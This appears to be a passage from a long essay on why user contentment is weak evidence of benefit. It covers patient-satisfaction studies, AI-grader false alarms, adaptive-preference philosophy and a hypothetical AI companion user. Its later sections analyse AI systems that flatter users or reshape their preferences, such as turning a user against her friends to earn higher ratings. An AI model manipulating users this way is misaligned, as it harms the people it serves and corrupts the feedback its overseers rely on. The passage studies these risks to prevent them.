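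Survival is much less disputed than most items on such lists, and researchers can observe it without asking anyone's opinion. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) compared it with patients' approval of their doctors. Among 36,428 American adults followed for an average of nearly four years, the most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of dying than the least satisfied quarter, after adjustment for health, income and many other factors. In a larger sample, the most satisfied patients also spent about 9% more on prescription drugs the following year.

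Fenton and colleagues suggested a mechanism that resembles sycophancy, in which patients ask for tests and treatments of little value, doctors agree, and the patients are pleased but sometimes suffer from the side effects. But sicker people may also depend more on their doctors and be more grateful to them. The researchers tried to rule out this explanation by leaving out patients who had three or more chronic diseases and rated their health as poor, and the link became stronger.

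*Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* reanalyzed the same data and gave more reason for doubt. It found a link between satisfaction and mortality for deaths that medical care could not have prevented, but no significant link for deaths that it could have. If pleasing patients led to dangerous care, the effect should appear in preventable deaths. Only one of the five survey questions, on whether doctors spent enough time with the patient, was significantly associated with mortality, and doctors may well spend more time with people who are dying. More than half of the patients moved to a different satisfaction quartile within a year, so one survey was a poor guide to their experience over several years.

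Some of the original team then repeated the study with 92,952 people. Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, found no link between satisfaction and death when they adjusted only for characteristics such as age, income and education. When they also adjusted for patients' reports of their own health, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying within two years. The link was significant only in women.

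One possible explanation is that some people rate everything generously. A generous rater who describes their health as "good" may be sicker than a harsh rater who says the same, so comparing people with equal self-reported health could make satisfied patients look unusually likely to die. Adjusting for chronic diseases and use of healthcare did not weaken the link, which is some evidence against this explanation. However, a count of diseases is a crude measure of illness.

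Other research links good patient experiences with good care. *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience* (2013) covered 55 studies and found consistent positive associations between patient experience and both safety and effectiveness. Picker's *New systematic review explores link between patient experience and patient safety* describes positive but less consistent results across 30 studies. Confounding can affect this research too. In *The Relationship between Patient Satisfaction with Service Quality and Survival*, Lis, Patel and Gupta (2015) recall that they had earlier found that satisfied cancer patients lived longer, but had warned that these patients might simply have been healthier.

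These studies show how hard it is to connect approval with harm using observational data, even when the harm is as clear as death. They don't establish that pleasing patients shortens their lives.

### AI graders and false alarms

An AI grader can read far more conversations than any team of clinicians. When Bentley and colleagues gave an AI judge the same form as their clinicians, its agreement with the clinicians' majority verdict was 0.81, slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another. AI judges have done less well with broader questions. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that their ratings of replies roughly tracked human ratings but were systematically too high.

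A grader's accuracy also depends on the cases in the test. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an AI grader caught 91.5–95.2% of the counselling dialogues that experts considered harmful, but its agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was only 0.33–0.39 (kappa). The dialogues came from a collection of unsafe ones, so a grader that flagged nearly every dialogue would also have caught most of the harmful ones.

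The filter in the UK trial had an easier test in another way. Its training data came from professionals who rated advice for harm but agreed little with each other (kappas of 0.11–0.35). Luettgau and colleagues discarded the least consistent raters' ratings and the most disputed replies. The filter then distinguished safe replies from harmful ones with 96% accuracy, in a test that left out the middle level of harm. Real conversations include many disputed and middling cases.

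Even a very accurate grader produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 760 of a million conversations (0.076%) are seriously distorting. A grader flags 95% of these (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of the others (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously distorting | 722 | 38 | 760 |
| Not seriously distorting | 9,992 | 989,248 | 999,240 |

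The grader catches 722 of the 760 distorting conversations but wrongly flags 9,992 others. If it flags Dana's conversation and we know nothing else about her, the chance that the conversation was seriously distorting is only about 7%. OpenAI makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Flags are more likely to be correct where problems are more common. In Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle, the rate of moderate or severe potential for distortion was about 8%. If the same grader were used to flag those cases and stayed as accurate, about 89% of its flags would be correct. It would probably be less accurate, because moderate cases are harder to tell apart from harmless ones.

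An assistant that looked for serious distortion and overruled every flagged user would therefore be wrong in most cases. Some responses to a flag do much less harm when the flag is wrong. If the assistant asked Dana how she knew that her sister had told their parents, and she had a good answer, she would lose a few seconds. More context could also make flags more accurate. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to the next, though only for acute risks such as suicide and violence.

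Flags are more useful for auditing a whole system, because an auditor doesn't need to know which individual flags are right. If a new version of the assistant halved the number of seriously distorting conversations in the example, flags would fall from about 10,714 to 10,357 per million. With a million conversations, even this 3% drop is larger than chance alone would usually produce.

The comparison works only if the rate of false alarms stays the same. If the new version had a warmer style and the grader wrongly flagged 1.04% of harmless conversations instead of 1%, this would add about 400 flags and completely hide the improvement. Auditors therefore need people to read a random sample of conversations from each version, including some that the grader passed. In the example, 500 flagged conversations would contain about 34 seriously distorting ones, which is enough to estimate how often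 the grader is right if the readers can agree on what counts as distortion.

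## Contentment that has adjusted to poor options

If Dana had stopped expecting company on Sundays, a well-being scale would show no loss. Her answers could be honest, and she might not be missing any fact, like the letter, that would change them. The counsellor might still suspect that she is content only because she has given up on anything better. Philosophers call a preference that has adjusted to limited options an adaptive preference. They have argued for more than forty years about whether such contentment is evidence that someone is doing well.

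### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term in *Sour Grapes* (1983), using the fable of a starving fox who can't reach some ripe grapes and decides they are too sour. He used it to criticize utilitarianism, which judges arrangements by how well they satisfy what people want. If the fox doesn't want the grapes, a utilitarian has to say he loses nothing when someone keeps them from him. But he stopped wanting them because he was sure he couldn't have them, so his not wanting them is a poor justification for keeping them out of reach.

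The fox in the fable also falsely believes that the grapes are sour, which one taste would correct. A fox who knows the grapes are sweet but no longer wants them is a harder case, because he has made no mistake about the facts.

Elster objected to only some desires that fit the world. The preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* contrasts the fox with a Stoic or a Buddhist, who wants desires that fit the world and works to acquire them through deliberate character planning. In the fox's case, a process working "behind his back" brings his desires into line with what he can get. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this process as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something unattainable.

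People can't observe this process in themselves, so Elster looked for other signs of it. One, as Nussbaum explains in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, is that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when circumstances do. Someone may prefer city life in the city and country life in the country, whereas what people learn from experience usually stays with them. Elster also looked at whether people were free to choose, because if a person wants to do something and is free to do it or not, necessity can't have shaped the want.

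Both signs can mislead. Nussbaum recounts an example that Brandt took from a newspaper advice column, about a man who grew up fatherless in the Depression and later became wealthy. He kept buying second-hand clothes and eating stale bread, to his family's distress. He was free to live better, but hardship had shaped what he wanted, and his wants didn't change when the hardship ended.

### Sen on people who expect little

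The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with people who had never learned to expect much than with those who, like the fox in the fable of the sour grapes, had once wanted something they couldn't get. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) imagined a poor, exploited, overworked and ill person whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure had made satisfied with life. He accepted that this person's happiness was worth having, but denied that it showed the person was doing well.

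In the same lecture, Sen noted that it makes sense for a person to say they still value something but have learnt to be happy without it. A follow-up question only about happiness would not reveal what the person lacks.

Adjusting one's hopes can also be sensible. Sen wrote in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987) that people with no prospect of change may do well to enjoy "small mercies" and to want only what seems feasible, since this spares them serious disappointment. But their deprivation then barely appears in any measure based on happiness or satisfied desires. They may not even think in terms of their own welfare. Sen mentions the common observation that a rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, might answer by describing how her family was doing, but her answer doesn't change whether she is undernourished.

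Sen's best-known evidence is a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with nearly half of widowers (accounts give 45.6% or 48.5%). Yet widows were generally worse nourished and less healthy than widowers.

The survey shows that self-reports can rank two groups in the wrong order, but it doesn't show exactly why. Some widows may have felt worse than they admitted. Nussbaum cites research from South Asia suggesting that women often say one thing in front of people with power over them and another to people they trust. The widowers' answers may be distorted too, because people used to being looked after can feel unusually discontented when they lose the person who did it. Low satisfaction can therefore mislead an observer as well as high satisfaction.

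### Nussbaum's list

Nussbaum thinks Elster condemned too many adjusted preferences. Children who want to fly like birds give up the idea and are probably better off for it. As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and other children want to be basketball stars, but most people come to want something they can achieve. Like the fox's change of mind about the grapes, these are unplanned adjustments to circumstances.

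Nussbaum thinks giving up the hope of being an opera star differs from the resignation of a feudal serf because of what the person has given up. People have a right to political equality and enough to eat, but not to be an opera star. Elster's account therefore needs a theory of which goods are central, and Nussbaum supplies one with her list of capabilities. When a society chooses its basic principles, she would count a habitual preference to have something on the list, but not an equally habitual preference to go without it.

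Nussbaum's cases come from India. Jayamma carried heavier loads than the men at a brick kiln for less pay, and supported her children while her husband spent his wages on himself. She didn't complain, because she saw no point in getting upset about things that couldn't change. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met women who had been severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but had apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. Afterwards they were much more discontented, and they also protested to the local government, washed more often and protected their food from flies. An evaluator who looked only at satisfaction would have judged the programme a failure.

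Critics ask what entitles feminists to tell these women what is good for them. Nussbaum replies that the list protects opportunities and leaves people free not to use them. She also quotes Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, who wrote from a British prison that Indians had developed "the mentality of a good country-house servant". Nehru identified adaptation in his own people, including himself, to argue for their independence.

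Nussbaum also replies that the changes go only one way. Women who learn to read don't wish to become illiterate again. People who have lived both ways consistently prefer one of them, which is better evidence than later gladness from people who would have been glad whatever happened. Some women return to traditional lives, but few of them want to abolish the choice. Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman in Pakistan, regretted giving up the veil but fiercely opposed making it compulsory.

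### Khader's definition

Serene Khader's 2011 book on adaptive preferences starts from the idea that oppressed people usually make reasonable choices among bad options. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader counts a preference as adaptive if it meets three conditions. The preference conflicts with basic flourishing, meaning a minimal standard of living well. The person formed it in conditions that don't favour such flourishing. Finally, we believe the person might be persuaded to change it by examining it and experiencing better conditions.

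On this definition, an adaptive preference can be conscious and need not be irrational. Khader also avoids saying that the bad conditions caused the preference, because she doesn't want to portray people as mere products of their circumstances. The last condition in the definition involves a prediction, so an observer can be wrong about it.

Khader describes three mistakes that observers make. They treat a choice among bad options as if it showed what the person would want with better ones. They overlook trade-offs that others have imposed on the person. For example, a woman who has unprotected sex with a husband who may have HIV might care about her health but risk it to keep her income and physical safety. Finally, observers mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

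The reviewer finds these warnings illuminating but asks why Khader calls some of the remaining cases adaptive preferences. If a woman's preference is reasonable and only her options are bad, it would be simpler to say that she chose under bad conditions. This seems right, and it matters in practice because the remedy is then to improve her options rather than change what she wants.

### Three hard cases

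Elster judges a preference by how it arose (a procedural test), while Nussbaum judges it by what it is for (a substantive test). The two tests often give different results.

| Case | How did the preference arise? | What is the preference for? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who lowers their hopes after an illness | Suspect if their hopes fell without their noticing | Acceptable unless they have given up something central |
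| A contented member of an oppressive household | Acceptable if she has thought it over and endorses it | Suspect if it means going without safety or an equal say |
| A monk who lives without money or sex | Acceptable if he chose it from real alternatives | Acceptable if he keeps the opportunity to live otherwise |

The Dish's *Disabled But Not Despairing* (2014) quotes Tom Shakespeare on what he calls coping, in which people who lose function gradually redefine their expectations. Someone who used to be content only with a ten-mile walk becomes happy with half a mile. If this change was unplanned, Elster's test makes it suspect, but it is hard to see what the person would gain by continuing to long for ten miles. Elster seems to have felt this difficulty. He opened his chapter with La Fontaine's version of the fable, which ends by asking whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining,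 and with the Alcoholics Anonymous prayer for serenity, courage and the wisdom to know what can be changed. The person would be mistaken to lower their hopes if physiotherapy could restore the longer walks and they had never asked about it.

A procedural test could approve too much in the household, because a woman might think carefully about her situation and endorse it by standards that the household taught her. Mill relied on people's knowledge of their own feelings in *On Liberty*, but he argued in *The Subjection of Women* that men had used education to make women willing to submit. He still opposed using force to end Mormon polygamy, because the women had entered it voluntarily. David Enoch calls this a rare and disturbing failure on Mill's part, since consent by the oppressed can't always justify an arrangement and is sometimes a sign of how deep the oppression goes. But even if the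 arrangement is unjust, a woman might not be better off leaving it, because she might have nowhere safe to go.

The monk is a hard case for a test based only on what a person prefers. In *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), Jessica Begon compares someone who joins a religious order, fully informed and free from pressure, with a woman in a patriarchal society who wants equally few material comforts. Only the woman's preference seems suspect, because she had no real alternative. The monk raised in a monastery from childhood lives exactly as the adult recruit does, but his situation is closer to the woman's.

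### What someone is owed and what is good for them

Begon thinks much of the dispute comes from using the term "adaptive preference" for two things. A preference is "well-being adaptive" if it is a poor guide to the person's own interests, so that they would be better off if they wanted something else and got it. It is "justice adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to. A kidnap victim who has grown attached to the kidnapper has a preference of both kinds. The fox's preference is only well-being adaptive, because he would be better off wanting and getting the grapes but has no right to them.

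The case of the Calcutta widows may be the reverse. A widow who gave her food to her children might have cared more about their welfare than her own, or expected them to look after her later. Going hungry could then have been her best available choice. It would still be wrong to conclude that she was entitled to less food, or that widowers should come first for medical care.

Begon counts a preference as justice adaptive if the person formed it without having had the relevant central capability. If they had that opportunity, the preference isn't justice adaptive, even if they don't value the opportunity. This avoids a circularity in Nussbaum's approach. Her list of central capabilities depends partly on agreement among people with reliable preferences, but a preference seems to be reliable only if it favours what is on the list.

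Only the first of Begon's two kinds matters to whether an exchange benefited a user. Many of the most convincing examples in this literature show that people's contentment isn't enough to determine what a society owes them. These examples give much less support to the claim that contented people are wrong about what is good for them in their actual situation.

### What disabled people report

Disability is an important test because observers can easily take a disabled person's contentment for resignation. In *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outside observers seemed to think such lives undesirable.

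The Independent Living Institute has published a list of similar findings. In one study, three-quarters of people with spinal cord injuries rated their quality of life as good or excellent. In another, fewer than a third of quadriplegic people who used ventilators were dissatisfied with their lives.

These figures alone can't show that outsiders are wrong, because someone who suspects adaptation would also expect high ratings. A 1990 study on the same list gives stronger evidence. Patients in rehabilitation after spinal cord injuries rated their own depression at about the same level as the general population did, but hospital staff consistently overestimated it, even though they worked with disabled people every day. The staff were judging how the patients felt, which the patients were in a much better position to know.

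Some studies also suggest that satisfaction is higher among people who have had longer to adjust. Lower expectations could explain this, but so could new skills. Shakespeare gives the example of a paralysed person who learns to get around in a wheelchair. This person has found another way to get what they wanted, so their rising satisfaction reflects a real improvement. Disability may still make a difference to some people, since nearly half of Albrecht and Devlieger's more seriously disabled group did not report a good or excellent quality of life.

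The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, raised this concern about the capabilities approach. As Begon presents the argument, Nussbaum's list includes bodily health and the use of the senses, so a disabled life falls short by definition, and anyone who prefers it must have an adaptive preference. Barnes compares disability to sex or sexuality. These may make a person's life harder, but that is no reason to be suspicious when the person values them. She would still distrust preferences that arise from wrongs such as abuse or kidnapping.

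Begon answers that the list need not have this result. A person can use the senses without having all five, and Barnes herself quotes a writer without sight or hearing who describes a world "built of touch-sensations". Much of what deaf or blind people lose comes from inaccessible schools, workplaces and public life, and few of them say they value being excluded. Both philosophers treat chronic pain as a different case, because no change in social attitudes would remove it completely.

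This reply defends the list by interpreting it more generously, which an observer would do only after listening to disabled people. An observer who treats every favourable report as a coping mechanism cannot discover their own mistakes, and neither can the doctor who attributes every patient's complaint to illness.

### Which premise the critics reject

The argument for discounting a contented person's satisfaction has three premises:

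1. Her preference formed because better options were missing.
2. A preference that forms in this way is a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it.
3. If a preference is a poor guide to what is good for her, other people may discount her satisfaction when it is met.

The conclusion is that other people may discount her satisfaction.

Barnes rejects the first premise for many disabled people. Observers often assume that nobody could like life with a disability for what it contains, so they infer that the person must have settled for it. They may have no other evidence of how the person came to prefer that life.

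Donald Bruckner rejected the second premise in 2009, arguing that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. He sorts them by the person's own appraisal. Someone who reflects on their shorter walks and is glad to enjoy them has a preference worth keeping, while a fox who realised why he had stopped wanting grapes might reject the change. Giving the person the final say is attractive, but it works badly when their upbringing has shaped both the preference and the standards they judge it by.

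Dale Dorsey made a more sweeping objection to the same premise in 2017. Dorsey took no position on whether the preferences in the standard examples are problematic, but argued that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. Two women might both be content to be undernourished, one because she stopped wanting more food when there was none, and the other because she picked up an ideal of thinness from magazines while living in a house full of food. Going hungry harms both, and scarcity does not explain what is wrong with the second woman's preference.

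Begon also limits the second premise. A preference that is only justice adaptive is a poor guide to what the person is owed, but it may be a good guide to her interests. The argument fails if someone shows that a preference is a poor guide to what she is owed and treats that as a reason to doubt that it is a good guide to her interests.

Sen's position gives a reason to doubt the third premise. Happiness has some value even when it comes from low expectations, so an observer who discounts it as evidence about the rest of a person's life should still count the happiness itself.

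Dorsey's objection still allows adaptation to explain why someone who is badly off doesn't complain, so silence doesn't prove that all is well. But adaptation doesn't show that the person is badly off. A thermometer stuck at 37 degrees can't show whether a patient has a fever. Someone who discounts Dana's contentment still needs separate evidence that she has lost something.

### Asking before overruling

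Even good grounds for suspecting that someone's contentment has adjusted to poor options don't entitle an observer to overrule them. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader proposes that institutions respond by talking with the people concerned and improving their conditions. Institutions begin with a deliberately vague idea of flourishing and work out with those people what it would mean in their lives. Where someone's preference is a rational response to bad options, institutions should change only the options.

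This answers much of the worry about paternalism, because the people affected help choose both the aim and the means. It also gives an observer a chance to discover any of the three mistakes before acting on them. Khader admits that some people may still not want to flourish after such a discussion, and that these cases remain difficult for the theory.

More options don't always help, either. One of Khader's examples is a woman whose new income makes her husband more violent. The income alone doesn't give her an option she can safely use, and the reviewer points out that she also needs protection from the violence.

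### A contented user of an AI companion

Suppose Ruth is 70 and lives alone. Her husband has died, and the bus that took her into town has stopped running. Most evenings she talks to an AI companion, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation over months or years. She says she is happy and no longer minds that nobody visits.

On Elster's test, it matters how she stopped minding. If she decided after the funeral that she would rather enjoy quiet evenings than wait for the phone to ring, she was planning her own character. If the wish for visitors simply faded when none came, she is more like the fox. But she may not know which of these happened. The person who came to enjoy shorter walks also shows that an unplanned adjustment can still be good.

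Nussbaum's list includes affiliation with other people, so the missing bus counts as a loss of opportunity even if Ruth is content. That is a good reason for the council to restore the bus, but not yet a reason to think the companion is bad for her.

An observer could make each of Khader's mistakes about Ruth. She may want visitors very much and be making the best of evenings without them. She may have turned down a lunch club because the journey hurts her hip. Or she may be a solitary person who seldom took the bus when it ran, in which case the observer is mistaking her way of living well for deprivation.

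The companion could find out more by asking Ruth whether there is anyone she would like to see more often. She could say yes and still be happy, as Sen pointed out. The companion could then mention a volunteer driver or help her write to an old friend. If she tried the lunch club for a few weeks and went back to her evenings at home, an observer would have much less reason to doubt her contentment. Refusing to try it would be weaker evidence, because a preference formed in hard times can outlast them, as it did for the man with the stale bread.

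If she went and loved it, this would suggest she had been missing company. It would not show that the companion had harmed her, since it may have been the best company available at the time. Taking it away before she had anything else would leave her with even fewer options.

The companion would be more open to blame if Ruth had been receiving invitations and started declining them because visitors seemed like hard work compared with a chatbot that never disagreed or got tired. It would then have helped create the preference it was satisfying, so her contentment would be poor evidence that it was good for her. Only trials can show how often companions lead people to turn down company in this way.

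## Preferences that the assistant itself has changed

Ruth had to adjust to losing a bus that would have stopped running whatever she thought about it. But if an AI companion has led her to prefer its company to visitors, it has helped to make her judge it favourably.

Ruth stopped minding the bus timetable, but nobody had kept adjusting it until she did. An AI companion trained on users' approval can get more of it either by giving people what they want or by changing what they want. A rating doesn't show which of these happened, and nobody at the company has to intend the change.

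### A month with an AI that seeks a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether this happens. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

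The researchers varied how relationship-seeking the model was, meaning how much it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, shared details about itself and signalled that it cared about the user. To do this, they trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers that pushes a model's internal activity towards a chosen kind of behaviour. Written instructions would have given weaker control, because users can talk a model out of them. The researchers added the vector at one of five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional and personal topics or UK policy.

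After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had tired slightly of the relationship-seeking versions and come to like the others more. Ratings of helpfulness barely differed. A developer who compared the versions on the first day would have overestimated how much people would keep enjoying the relationship-seeking ones.

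Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished, which the researchers call separation distress. This distress was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and rose faster over the month. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it may be ordinary reluctance to see the conversations end. But people who had used these versions were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no detectable effect on that inclination a month later.

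The relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood slightly after each conversation, but this effect shrank as the weeks passed. By the end of the month they had made no detectable difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and contact with others). The plausible range for the effect on emotional health was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a large average benefit or harm is unlikely.

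Enjoyment, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth, about +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model was equivalent to about +0.28.

### Wanting it more while liking it less

Averages can hide people who react differently, so Kirk and colleagues estimated each participant's trends in "liking" and "wanting". Liking was how likeable and engaging the participant found the AI, and wanting was their separation distress.

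| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less resemble, in a mild form, people with an addiction who keep pursuing something they enjoy less and less. To show how much the type of AI affected this, the researchers used the number needed to harm, which epidemiologists use to describe risks:

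number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, we would expect one more to show this pattern, or about 4 more in every 100. The difference was larger between people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking AI and people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one. There, we would expect one more for every 11 people, or about 9 more in every 100.

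"Harm" is a strong word for this pattern, since someone can show it without being worse off. The classification used only the direction of each trend, so a tiny fall in liking counted as much as a steep one. Wanting was measured by a single question, asked four times. The study gives better evidence that two kinds of approval can diverge. If a developer asked users at the end of the month whether they would miss the AI, the relationship-seeking versions would score well, although they had been no more helpful and had produced no detectable gain in well-being.

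Taking away the AI's memory of the user would probably not prevent this. Kirk and colleagues also varied whether the model remembered earlier conversations, and this made little difference to most outcomes. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships every day for five days. People's sense of closeness to the AI and their view of its competence changed mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it had personal information about them.

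### Judging friends by a new standard

An assistant can also change how people judge the alternatives to it. Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 participants in total, including the experiment in which 54.6% of people chose a sycophantic assistant. The largest study followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging assistant, and a fourth group had none. The researchers chose topics on which flattery could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

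The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The study did not detect that the sycophantic group spent less time with other people or felt less understood by them. But they felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

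The researchers think that being understood without effort raises the standard by which people judge their friends. In another of the studies, with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation led participants to expect that making a friend, relative or partner understand them would take more effort. This is roughly the reverse of an adaptive preference, because people become less satisfied with company that hasn't got worse. But someone whose friends never listen might learn from an AI what it is like to be heard, and be right to want more from them.

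The difference in satisfaction is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and self-reported. The researchers had planned to measure it, but not as a main outcome. Their explanation is less certain than the difference itself, because they randomised which assistant people used but not how well understood people felt. The sycophantic assistant had no distinct effect on general mood, and three weeks is too short to show whether the drop in satisfaction would grow or fade.

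The people who chose the sycophantic assistant were in a separate study, so they had not knowingly accepted less satisfying friendships. They chose after three brief conversations, too soon to notice an effect that might take weeks to appear.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so. At follow-up, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. These links were weak, with one standard deviation more chatbot use associated with about 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being through reduced in-person contact.

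This could be because chatbots displace friends, or because people talk to chatbots when they have fewer friends to see. The survey measured in-person contact only at follow-up, so it can't show which came first. The result is also less certain because 62.9% of participants dropped out. People with lower well-being at the start were more likely to return, and a statistical correction for dropout can't remove every such difference.

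### Three ways to score two evenings

Even a developer who knew exactly how a companion would change Ruth would still have to decide which of her preferences it should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard training methods assume that the way a person evaluates outcomes stays the same. Carroll and colleagues instead consider a trajectory, which records what the AI does, what happens and how the person's preferences change at each step. They use "preferences" broadly, to include any beliefs and moods that affect the person's evaluations.

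Take two evenings, Monday and Tuesday, and suppose that any change in Ruth's preferences happens overnight and lasts. Let R(Monday, start) be the score that her starting preferences give to Monday evening, and R(Monday, end) the score that her final preferences give to it. A developer could add up the scores in three ways:

- initial preferences: R(Monday, start) + R(Tuesday, start)
- current preferences: R(Monday, start) + R(Tuesday, end)
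- final preferences: R(Monday, end) + R(Tuesday, end)

At the start, Ruth would like to see more of her friends. The companion can help her invite one over, which doesn't change her preferences. It can chat so charmingly that she comes to prefer chatting with it to seeing them. Or it can disparage her friends until she thinks the companion is the only one who understands her. The numbers in the table are invented, and bold marks the highest total in each column.

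| What the companion does on both evenings | Score per evening, starting preferences | Score per evening, final preferences | Total by initial preferences | Total by current preferences | Total by final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps her invite a friend | 5 | 5 | **10** | 10 | 10 |
| Chats charmingly | 3 | 8 | 6 | **11** | 16 |
| Runs her friends down | −4 | 9 | −8 | 5 | **18** |

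Each way of scoring favours a different act. Scoring by Ruth's final preferences favours disparaging her friends, which her starting preferences rate worst, and that act's entire advantage comes from having changed her. If someone asked Ruth on Tuesday night, she would sincerely say that both evenings had been lovely. This is manufactured gratitude again, except that training on final preferences would reward a system for producing it.

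Scoring by current preferences can still reward changing Ruth, although it seems safer because it counts her objection on Monday. She objects only once, and after she changes she approves every evening. With the numbers in the table, running her friends down overtakes charming chat on the ninth evening, by 68 points to 67. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which a person can change once and can't change back. If the changed person would give higher average scores in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will score higher by changing them.

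Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem, because some kinds of influence work only in the short run. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but makes people trust the recommendations less later.

Initial preferences give the right answer for Ruth because she started with a reasonable wish. Carroll and colleagues also imagine Charlie, who begins using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot that served his initial preferences would encourage that thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question it. In another of their examples, adapted from Parfit, Derek wants to be a poet even if it won't make him happy. His assistant encourages him, and he becomes a poet and hates it. An assistant that served his initial preferences would still keep him writing.

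Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods resemble these options. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time score each step by the user's current preferences. Training a chatbot on people's choices between answers is closer to using final preferences, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. Such training gives the chatbot an incentive to flatter, sound authoritative or hide information. The comparison is loose, since a contractor who rates one answer has much less time to change than someone who talks to an AI companion for months.

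### Looking for a safer score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each has a serious drawback. A developer could judge everything by the preferences Ruth would have developed without the AI, but then the AI couldn't help her improve on them. If the developer forbade the AI to alter how her preferences develop, the AI would often be unable to act. The developer could also privilege one set of preferences, such as those of an idealized Ruth, but somebody would have to choose that set.

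Their most cautious proposal lets the AI act only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. This avoids harming Ruth by the standards of any person she might become, but it also lets any one of those possible people block an action. For example, the companion could turn Ruth against her friends, and she might then prefer an empty evening to a visit from one of them. Because she could come to have that preference, the rule would stop the companion from helping Ruth as she is now to invite a friend. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may often recommend doing nothing.

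Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, instead let the AI pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being, but only within limits on how it may change that person. One limit caps how dissatisfied the person would be, looking back with the preferences they end up with. On its own, this cap would allow the companion to disparage Ruth's friends, because she would end up with no complaint.

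Other limits might cover this case. Kanwal and Tran would restrict how far and how fast the AI may move a person's preferences from a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, what a human tutor would have done. They would also forbid the AI to make a person's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape what the person wants. The companion would break this rule if it turned Ruth against her friends by falsely telling her that they had forgotten her, but not if it charmed her with true stories.

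Kanwal and Tran leave most of the difficult choices open. They don't specify how or when to measure later dissatisfaction, or which past events to count as ones that could have gone differently. They also don't say how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, how much change to allow, which baseline to use or how to estimate errors in someone's beliefs. They concede that a baseline of not intervening works badly in some cases, such as addiction, where leaving a person's preferences alone lets the harm continue.

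Their limit on influence also measures only how much a user's preferences change, regardless of the direction. A companion that revived Ruth's wish for visitors could use up as much of its allowance as one that ended that wish. To treat the two differently, a developer has to judge which changes are good for her.

### Teaching also changes what people want

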